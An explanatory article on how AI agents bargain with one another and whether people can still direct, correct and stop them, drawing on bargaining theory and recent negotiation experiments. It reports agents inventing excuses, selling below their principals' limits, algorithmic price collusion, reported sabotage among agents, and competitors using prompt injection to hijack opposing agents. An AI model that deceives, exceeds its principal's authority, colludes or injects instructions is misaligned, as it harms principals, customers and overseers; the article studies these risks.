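# How advanced AI systems negotiate with one another, and whether people can control them

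## The basic ideas: agents, bargaining and control

AI systems that have different goals, or that act for different people, negotiate to settle who gets what and who does what. For example, an agent that buys for one company may haggle with an agent that sells for another. Researchers also study negotiation among systems far more capable than today's, whose bargains could involve much larger stakes. The subject draws on AI safety research and on bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that goes back to 1950. Researchers want to know whether capable systems will reach agreements that serve everyone better than a failed deal or a fight, and whether people can still direct, correct and stop the systems while they negotiate.

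### Agents and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps with little supervision. Most current agents consist of a large language model with ordinary software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes these agents as working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through whatever the software connects it to (files, web access, other programs), observes what happened and plans again. The loop lets an agent try another approach when the first one fails.

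The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, a user who asks an agent to sell a bicycle or dispute a medical bill gives it the authority to bind them, some private information, and a stake in the outcome. American agency law requires anyone acting for a principal to be loyal, stay within the authority granted, keep confidences, and be candid and diligent. The usual measures of negotiating skill are how often an agent closes a deal and how much it gains, but an agent could score well on both while breaking all of these duties.

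In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) describe an agent selling a used car for $15,000 on behalf of an owner who has privately said she would take $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would accept. An agent trained to help whoever is talking to it would answer, and the owner would lose up to $3,000. Companies already sell agents for this kind of work. Pine AI's product disputes bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices and availability. The other party on those calls is usually a person. When that party also uses an agent, two AI systems negotiate with conflicting instructions.

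Agents with different principals can meet in ways other than haggling. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a communication standard for such meetings, describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents work on the same software. Alice's agent patches a security bug in the login code while Bob's agent reorganises the same files, and one may silently overwrite the other's work. Nobody has authority over both agents, as a shared principal would, so a settlement has to come from an agreement between the principals, a policy they fixed in advance, or an arbiter they both accept. The same difficulty arises when family members' agents plan a joint holiday, or when rival teams' agents compete for time on a shared computing cluster.

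Goals can also differ because one company has given two agents tasks that compete for the same budget, or because training has left a system with a goal that nobody intended. Bargaining theory covers all these cases, since it takes the parties' goals as given and describes what each would accept.

### What an agreement has to beat

Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, dispute 100 units of a resource, say hours on a computing cluster. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, whether through a lawsuit between their owners or through attacks on each other's systems. The winner of a fight takes all 100 units. A wins with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10 units whoever wins. On average, then, a fight is worth:

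- to A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- to B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

These two values make up the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. A will refuse any split that gives it less than 50, and B will refuse any split that gives it less than 30, so A can get at most 70. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that leave every party at least as well off as no agreement. Here it is every split of the 100 units that gives A between 50 and 70. The car owner's $12,000 is one end of such a range, which is why the buyer wants to know it.

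Every split in the range is a Pareto improvement on fighting, meaning it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from a 55–45 split to a 60–40 split is not a Pareto improvement, because A's gain is B's loss. Both splits lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A and B therefore share an interest in avoiding the fight but have opposing interests in which split they choose.

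The model comes from the study of war. The political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly for both sides. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets the value of the whole stake at 1, with *p* as side A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as the two sides' costs of fighting. It shows that both sides prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to a war. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, so a bargain that both prefer exists whenever fighting costs anything at all. The proof assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stake, if necessary with side payments or a lottery. Fearon thought none of these assumptions particularly demanding. If they hold, opposed interests alone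 cannot explain a fight between rational parties, and Fearon looked for the explanation mainly in private information and in promises that nobody can enforce.

### Which agreement?

The range in the example leaves 20 units to argue over. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences, and set conditions that a fair bargain between them should meet:

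- The parties never settle on one agreement when another would be better for both.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves the outcome unchanged.
- The units in which each party's satisfaction is expressed make no difference.

Only one rule, the Nash bargaining solution, meets all of these conditions. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If A receives *x* units, A gains *x* − 50 and B gains (100 − *x*) − 30, so the product is (*x* − 50)(70 − *x*). At *x* = 55 the product is 5 × 15 = 75, and at *x* = 60 it reaches its maximum of 10 × 10 = 100. The solution therefore gives A 60 units and B 40.

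The first two conditions are enough to produce this answer. A and B have 20 units of possible gain to share and their positions are symmetrical, so each gains 10. Nash's other conditions extend the reasoning to asymmetrical cases. The proof rescales both parties' satisfaction so that the agreement with the highest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. It then places all the available agreements inside a larger, symmetrical set, for which the first two conditions select that same agreement. Under the third condition, removing the extra options does not change which agreement is selected.

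Gains need not be equal when the parties cannot transfer value freely. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack trade small goods without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale.

A party's position also depends on how much a fight would hurt it. If fighting hurt B by 30 units instead of 10, B's disagreement value would fall from 30 to 10, the range would run from 50 to 90, and the Nash solution would move to 70–30. B would get 10 units less even though its chance of winning had not changed. Each party therefore has a reason to make disagreement worse for the other. Nash's first paper excluded this possibility by assuming that neither bargainer could affect the other without consent.

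Nash's rule is not the only reasonable one. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of conditions leads to a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the running example both rules give 60–40. Suppose a regulation then forbids any agreement giving A more than 60. Nash's rule still gives 60–40, because the regulation removes only options that the parties would not have chosen. But A's largest possible gain has shrunk to 10 while B's is still 20, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives B twice as much gain as A, a split of roughly 57–43. Two agents could therefore each follow a defensible idea of fairness and still make incompatible demands.

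### When each party chooses alone

Both of these rules describe what the parties would agree to, while a Nash equilibrium describes where they may end up when each chooses for itself. It is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

If A and B cannot split the resource, they can only fight or yield. In the version of this game in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a side that fights an opponent who yields takes the whole resource, worth 100, and loses nothing. A side that yields gets nothing. If both fight, A gets 50 and B gets 30. Each side therefore does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to fight, although both would prefer the 60–40 split.

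The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this kind. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a paper on cooperation between computer programs, the outcomes are as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

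A gets 1 more by defecting whatever B does (3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement on it. Political scientists have long modelled arms races this way, since each state prefers to arm whether or not its rival does. Talking beforehand does not help by itself, because a player who has promised to cooperate still does better by defecting. The players need commitment, a step that binds a party to a future action in a way others can rely on.

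Nash had human bargainers in mind, such as trading nations, or employers and unions. A second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), approached the solution both from general conditions and from a model of the negotiation itself. A later article with the same title (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to bargainers who can threaten each other. Fearon's work brought bargaining models to a wide readership in the study of war, and Clifton's research agenda applied them to advanced AI. Clifton expected machines to differ from human bargainers in their ability to make credible commitments, modify themselves and model one another. Meetings between advanced agents were still fairly rare in early 2025. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues were describing organisations that deployed agents rapidly and expected them to deal with the agents of customers and suppliers.

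### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models that had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. When one model had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models were already old in 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism does not depend on weak models, since either convention works when both models follow it.

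Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly differ. The fight between A and B qualifies because it leaves them with 80 units on average, while an agreement would have left them with 100. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the ruin of a fishery that several agents share also qualify.

Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of people outside the group or against their principals' wishes. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted so as to collude. In the example above, if A and B were rival sellers and the 100 units were customers' money, the peaceful split would harm the customers.

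More capable agents should miscoordinate less, because they can better communicate their plans and conventions. But Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may worsen conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' incentives. For the same reason, they argue that alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on its principal's values, is not enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, two loyal agents both defect, and each principal gets 1 when mutual cooperation would have given each 2.

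### What human control means

Human control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems. Directing a system means setting its goal and limits, as the car owner does when she names her lowest price. Correcting it means changing its behaviour or goal after something has gone wrong, for example by revising the instructions or retraining the model. Stopping it means interrupting what it is doing. People may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an owner may be able to switch off an agent but not follow its bargaining well enough to correct it. Switching off the agent also does not cancel a contract it has already signed. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not try to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off.

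Even with a corrigible system, someone must be in a position to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists authority, relevant skill, willingness to intervene, and a correct understanding of the situation as requirements for overseers. The intervention must also be available, address the risk at hand, and not take too much time or effort. If an agent closes a deal within seconds, its overseer may have no chance to intervene, even with full authority to do so.

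Controlling one system is different from controlling the outcome that many systems produce together. Suppose the owners of A and B each have an off switch that works perfectly. If A's owner stops A while B fights on, B takes all 100 units, and A's owner gets nothing instead of the 50 they could expect from fighting. B's owner faces the same choice, so neither owner can end the fight alone without losing it. Ending it on better terms requires an agreement between the owners or someone with authority over both.

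The summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) starts from the premise that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. The full study distinguishes three settings. Inside one organisation, a single authority can inspect and halt every agent. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can do this for every agent. On the open internet there is no central authority, and control depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise treats the stability of groups of agents as a separate principle from the ability to interrupt an agent and from human oversight.

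*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of extreme risks, applies the same distinction to whole societies. People need to be able to detect a dangerous process, locate its source and interrupt it while essential services keep running. If a hospital or a power grid has come to depend on the agents, an off switch may still work but do too much harm to use, unless somebody has kept an alternative ready.

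## How AI agents communicate and strike deals today

AI agents can already handle a purchase without supervision, from learning what a person wants to agreeing on a price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes many such deals, made during a week in which 69 of the AI company's San Francisco employees let agents trade their belongings. Every agent ran on one of the company's Claude language models. In one deal, the agent of an employee called Rowan agreed to buy a folding bicycle for $65 from the agent of a colleague called Celine, and neither employee took part in the bargaining.

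### One deal from start to finish

Before the bicycle deal, Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before it starts work. Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and the agents could not consult anyone afterwards, so they had no way to learn what a participant had forgotten to mention. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

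Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how much an agent learns from such a conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But it found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

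An agent then has to find a counterpart. Rowan's agent advertised on Slack, the company's chat software, where a program gave the agents turns in random order to list items, make offers or close deals. The agent announced in its advertisement that it had up to $100 to spend. This revealed little because Anthropic had given every participant $100. In an ordinary market, every seller would have learned the most the buyer could pay, much as the agent in Li and Shi's car example reveals the owner's lowest price.

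In 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents find and message each other without sharing a chat channel. An agent that follows the standard publishes a machine-readable description of what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents, including those built by different companies, can then send it messages and tasks in a fixed format. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent2Agent as groundwork for widespread negotiation between agents. But a message format does not determine which of several interested buyers should get an item. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading rules, identifies this allocation of goods as the layer still missing from the standards for commerce between agents.

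Celine's agent answered the advertisement with a ten-year-old folding bicycle at about $75. Rowan's agent mentioned the repairs the bicycle needed and offered $55, and Celine's agent suggested $65. The agents negotiated in ordinary English, which is flexible but often vague. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market. In their simulated market, agents use one command to send a message and another to make an offer, so software can determine exactly what each side has agreed to.

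Language models also sometimes invent facts. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one of the agents blamed a late reply on a move to a new home. Anthropic says the agent made this up, and suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day with the dog still went ahead, but a buyer could lose money if an agent invented details about the goods.

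Rowan's agent accepted the $65 without asking Rowan. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way outside an experiment. Human approval would catch some mistakes but slow the agents down, and speed is part of their appeal. *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a student-built platform where farmers and food buyers can reach a deal in 22 seconds instead of days.

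The last step is to carry out the deal. The employees exchanged their goods in person, and Anthropic settled payment by adjusting the value of each participant's gift card, so no seller had to worry about being paid. Strangers would need a contract or some other means of enforcement.

### Unequal agents in the same market

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants did not know how the markets differed or which one would lead to real exchanges. The real exchanges came from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for just over $4,000 in total.

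The mixed markets assigned Opus or the weaker Haiku to participants at random, which separates the effect of the model from the habits of the person using it. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12.

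When Haiku sold Celine's bicycle, the same buyer paid only $38. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby, and the buyer talked it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) also found that the side with the weaker agent does worse in simulated shopping. Buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. These figures are closer than they look because profit is only part of the price. If a seller pays $80 for an item and sells it for $100, a 2% cut in the price removes 10% of the profit.

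The Stanford comparison included models of very unequal ability. Fanatical Futurist (2025), a technology blog, reports that OpenAI's o3 had the best overall results, while the much older GPT-3.5 earned the least as a seller and spent the most as a buyer. Few people would now choose GPT-3.5 to negotiate for them, so the study's largest losses may exaggerate the gap between agents people actually use.

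Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, compared models that were closer in age. They used o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 real listings from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations across 25 pairings. The listings were real, but the researchers drew each side's price limit at random and kept it secret from the other side.

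In 400 of the 600 listings, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so there was a range of prices both would accept. If the seller will take no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100, they have $40 to share. A price of $90 gives the seller $30 of that, or 75%. The table shows each model's average share when it reached a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
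| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Nash's solution would split the gain equally, since both sides measure their gains in dollars. DeepSeek-V3 came close to an equal split when it bargained with itself. With o3 on both sides, the seller got 67.7% of the gain. Sellers always named the first price in this market, and o3 gained more from that advantage than the other models did. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the role. A buyer using o3 against DeepSeek-V3 got 61.8% of the gain, while a buyer using Gemini 2.5 Flash against o3 got 11.6%.

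As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round on average. A seller with a $100 minimum following this pattern would ask for $304, then about $192, then about $141. Starting high gives the seller room to find out how much each buyer will pay, and conceding quickly keeps the buyer in the negotiation. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

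Despite bargaining hard, o3 closed the most deals, 98.0% of those possible as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but closed only 86.4%. It did better on expensive goods, where the bargaining range is wider and a clumsy offer is more likely to fall inside it. Its share of the gain rose from 17% for the buyers with the lowest limits to 30% for those with the highest, while o3's share varied by only about six percentage points.

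These results are for 2025 models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Yale promoted an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among "five leading AI models". The description fits the April paper by Bergemann and colleagues, but the models in that paper were no longer the leading ones by December.

### Agents compared with people

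Comparing models with each other does not show whether any of them bargains well by human standards. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google DeepMind and Harvard, had people and agents play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everybody. Chips of the other colours are worth between 10 cents and a dollar, depending on the player, and players cannot see each other's values. Players take turns proposing a swap, which either of the others can accept.

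The researchers recruited 216 people, who kept the money they made. They then repeated each game with groups of language models, either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with groups of Bayesian agents, which are conventional programs written for this one game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of possible values for the other players' chips. After every acceptance or refusal, it removes the values that the response rules out, and it proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

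The Bayesian agents gained the most. In the simplest version of the game, they reached 74% of the largest total gain possible from trading. GPT-4o did about as well as the people, who did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

But players with equal scores behaved very differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, apparently out of a sense of fairness. The language models made generous offers, sometimes giving five chips for one, and other players usually accepted them. Many of the models' proposals would have lost them money. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused. A company that checked only the average profit would not learn that its agent was giving goods away in some trades.

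GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer agents do better against people. *PieArena* (2026), which uses cases from business-school negotiation courses, found statistically significant evidence that several language-model agents match or exceed top students. But an agent that does well in one kind of negotiation may do badly in another. When Qian and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash in the chip game, it failed to make even basic profitable trades. The same model closed most of its deals in the Yale market, where it received detailed bargaining advice and had to negotiate only the price.

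### Instructions and warmth

In Project Deal, better instructions did not make up for a weak model. Some participants asked their agents to be friendly to their colleagues, and others asked them to open low and push hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic took this into account, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices, and they did not make a sale more likely. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay significantly less.

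Project Deal had only 69 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Project Swap tested the question with far more data, because Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, an agent's results depended more on its model than on its instructions. The Yale and DeepMind studies found similar results. Bergemann and colleagues gave all five models the same bargaining advice, including to open aggressively, and the results still differed widely. Qian and colleagues gave some of their agents a more deliberate procedure for choosing proposals, but it did not significantly raise those agents' gains.

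The main evidence that instructions matter comes from a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Vaccaro and colleagues had 278 people from more than 40 countries write prompts for negotiating agents. Participants could practise on the sale of a used lamp and, later, on a rental contract. In the final round, their agents negotiated the sale of a chair, where price was the only issue. They also negotiated a rental contract and a job contract, which covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. Across all rounds, 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations.

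A language model scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and sympathy toward the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness about one's own). Warm agents did better on every main measure. They earned more for themselves, created more total value for the two sides, and left their counterparts more satisfied. They also asked more questions and expressed more thanks.

Warm agents had an advantage because they reached more deals. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the contract negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents had earned fewer points than cold ones, while dominant agents had earned more. As a hypothetical example, a warm agent that reaches a deal in 90 of 100 negotiations, at 10 points each, earns 900 points, while a cold agent that reaches 70 deals at 12 points each earns 840.

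Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor results as a buyer are consistent with this. Warmth in the MIT study meant tone and attention to the other side, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up money quickly. An agent can thank its counterpart, ask what it needs and still hold its price. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmth and dominance worked independently, so users can prompt an agent to show both.

The competitors chose their own prompts, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were also better in other ways. With 180,000 negotiations, even a small effect can be statistically significant. The competition therefore shows that agents with different instructions get different results, but not that good instructions could make a weak model negotiate as well as a strong one.

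Some competitors used prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a message so that the other side's model follows it. This would make no sense against a person, but Walsh, who summarised the competition for MIT's business school, reports that it can be highly effective between agents. Other competitors had their agents conceal their strategy or reason step by step before each reply.

Further training can change a model's bargaining more deeply than a prompt does. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small open models to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but made them close fewer deals. The models then practised against GPT-4.1, with rewards for good outcomes. This restored the lost deals but reduced their share of the gain somewhat. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a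 foolish acceptance.

### Breaking the principal's limits

Agents sometimes break even an instruction as simple as a principal's price limit. In the Stanford study, one buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but the buyer's agent accepted a price of $900.

The Yale experiment used stricter instructions, which prohibited deals at a loss and told the agent to calculate its gain before every decision. When a profitable deal was possible, each model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. The 200 listings where the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum were a harder test, because the only correct outcome was no deal. Buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of these cases. Sellers broke theirs more often, with GPT-4.1 at 2.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.9%.

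These averages don't show how much the opponent mattered. Against o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Each seller faced five opponents equally often, so GPT-4.1's average of 2.3% is exactly what it would be with no losing sales to the other four. The same arithmetic works for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Practically all of these two models' losing sales were therefore to o3, the strongest buyer. A principal who tested an agent only against average opponents would greatly underestimate its risk of selling at a loss to a strong one.

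As a seller, o3 never broke its limit in these cases, which suggests that more capable models follow their instructions better. But whether a weaker agent breaks its limit also depends on its opponent's skill, and opponents have improved since 2025 too.

### Whether the losing side notices

People can switch to a better agent or complain only if they realise that they are losing. Among the experiments described here, only Project Deal asked the people whom the agents represented to judge their own results. Participants compared what they had bought and sold in all four markets, without knowing which models had represented them. Twenty-eight of them had had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and eleven their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have picked Opus about one time in six.

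Participants also rated the individual deals about equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Participants were satisfied with the service overall, and 46% said they would pay for it.

The small sums may explain part of this. Few people would mind paying $2.45 too much for a colleague's old book, but many might well notice an extra $2,000 on a car. However, these participants could compare their deals with what other agents had achieved for the same goods, which ordinary customers can't do. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher on the Stanford study, would like companies to be more open about their use of AI, with policymakers requiring it if necessary.

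Satisfaction is also a poor guide to the quality of a deal. In the MIT competition, counterparts rated warm agents higher. Warm agents also tended to earn less in the deals they made, so the ratings could reflect better terms for the counterpart as well as a pleasant tone. The raters were AI agents too, although their scores correlated moderately with people's.

### Larger stakes

Companies have started to use negotiating agents for more than second-hand goods. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart uses an automated platform for supplier contracts that are too numerous for its staff to negotiate one by one. A small supplier in such a system may have to negotiate much of its income using a weaker agent than its customer's. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large economy of agents to emerge with few barriers between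 it and the human economy, and warn that it could make inequality worse. They suggest auctions as one way to allocate resources more fairly.

Better models will not necessarily remove this gap. If every agent improves, agents should invent details and break limits less often. But two sides haggling over a price are dividing a fixed gain, so the result depends on how good each agent is compared with its opponent. A principal who can afford only last year's model may stay at a disadvantage even if that model is very capable.

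The agents in Project Deal also had little reason to harm each other. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, and it expects companies may have stronger incentives to manipulate other people's agents or extract their secrets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of agents.

Failing to reach a deal also did little harm in all of these experiments. An agent that walked away from the Yale market scored zero, and a participant whose bicycle did not sell kept it. No agent could start a lawsuit or attack the other side's systems, as A and B could in the dispute over computing time, so none had to decide whether to believe a threat. Even under these mild conditions, o3 missed 2% of the possible deals as a buyer and more than 4% as a seller.

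## Why capable bargainers can fail to agree

If rational parties fight even though fighting wastes resources, something must have kept them from finding an agreement that both would prefer, or from trusting it. In the dispute over computing time, A and B would both do better with a 60–40 split than by fighting, even though no higher authority stops them from fighting and each expects to gain more from a fight than it loses. Scholars often use these same two conditions to explain why states go to war. Fearon thought that many standard accounts like these don't explain what prevented an agreement.

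Fearon's two main explanations for failed bargaining were private information, which a side may have reason to misrepresent, and promises that nobody can enforce. Researchers who study advanced AI also worry that bargaining could fail because both sides have bound themselves to demands that cannot both be met.

### Secrets about strength

So far, A and B have both known that A would win a fight with probability 0.6. Suppose instead that A is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.5 chance, and that only A knows which. A fight still takes 10 units from each side.

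| | Fight is worth to A | Fight is worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strong** | 70 | 10 |
| **A is weak** | 40 | 40 |

B makes a single final offer, and A accepts anything at least as good as fighting. If B offers 70 units, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 40, a weak A accepts and B keeps 60, but a strong A fights and leaves B with 10 on average. When A is strong with probability *q*, the lower offer is therefore worth to B 60(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 60 − 50*q*. This is more than the 30 B keeps with the higher offer whenever *q* is below 0.6.

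If *q* = 1/3, A's overall chance of winning is 0.6, as before. B expects about 43 units from the low offer and 30 from the safe one, so it makes the low offer, and the two sides fight one time in three. This is a sensible gamble for B, although each fight destroys 20 units that the two sides could have shared. Fearon proved more generally that a side will demand enough to run some risk of war if it is unsure how much a fight would cost its opponent and its own costs are not too high.

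Luck then partly determines which disputes end in a fight. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon's article, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

A could try to prevent the fight by telling B that it is strong. But a weak A would say the same thing, since B would raise its offer from 40 to 70 if it believed the claim. Fearon showed that when a side can make announcements without penalty, they change neither the demand nor the risk of war, at least if the side making the demand does not choose it at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some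 blustering in St. Petersburg".

A claim of strength is more believable if making it requires a sacrifice or risk that a weak party would not want to accept. States mobilise troops or stake their reputation for this reason. These steps are informative partly because they create a real danger of war, so a state may have to risk war to show that it is willing to fight.

Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and an effective plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have helped them counter it. An AI system whose strength lay in an undiscovered flaw in its opponent's software would have the same problem, because the opponent could repair the flaw as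 soon as it saw the proof.

When both sides are optimistic about winning, they can fail to see any bargaining range. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A demands at least 70 units and B at least 50, which together exceed the 100 available by 20. Fearon argued that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement must arise because one party knows something the other does not.

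### Secrets about price

Private information can also prevent a deal when nobody is threatening anybody. In a sale, the secrets are usually the two sides' price limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any bargaining procedure could meet three requirements at once:

- The object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
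- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to contribute money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee a deal whenever the buyer's highest acceptable price exceeds the seller's lowest, if each side's limit is private, either side can walk away and no outsider subsidizes the deal. The proof assumes that the two limits are independent, that they can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges, and that both parties are indifferent to risk. The result applies to haggling, sealed bids and a mediator who hears both sides in confidence.

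Capable bargainers can fail to agree because each side can gain by misstating what the object is worth to them. A buyer who understates its value pays less in deals that would have gone through anyway, and a seller gains by overstating it. To make honesty worthwhile for both, a procedure would have to give each side so much of the gain from trade that the two shares added up to more than the total gain.

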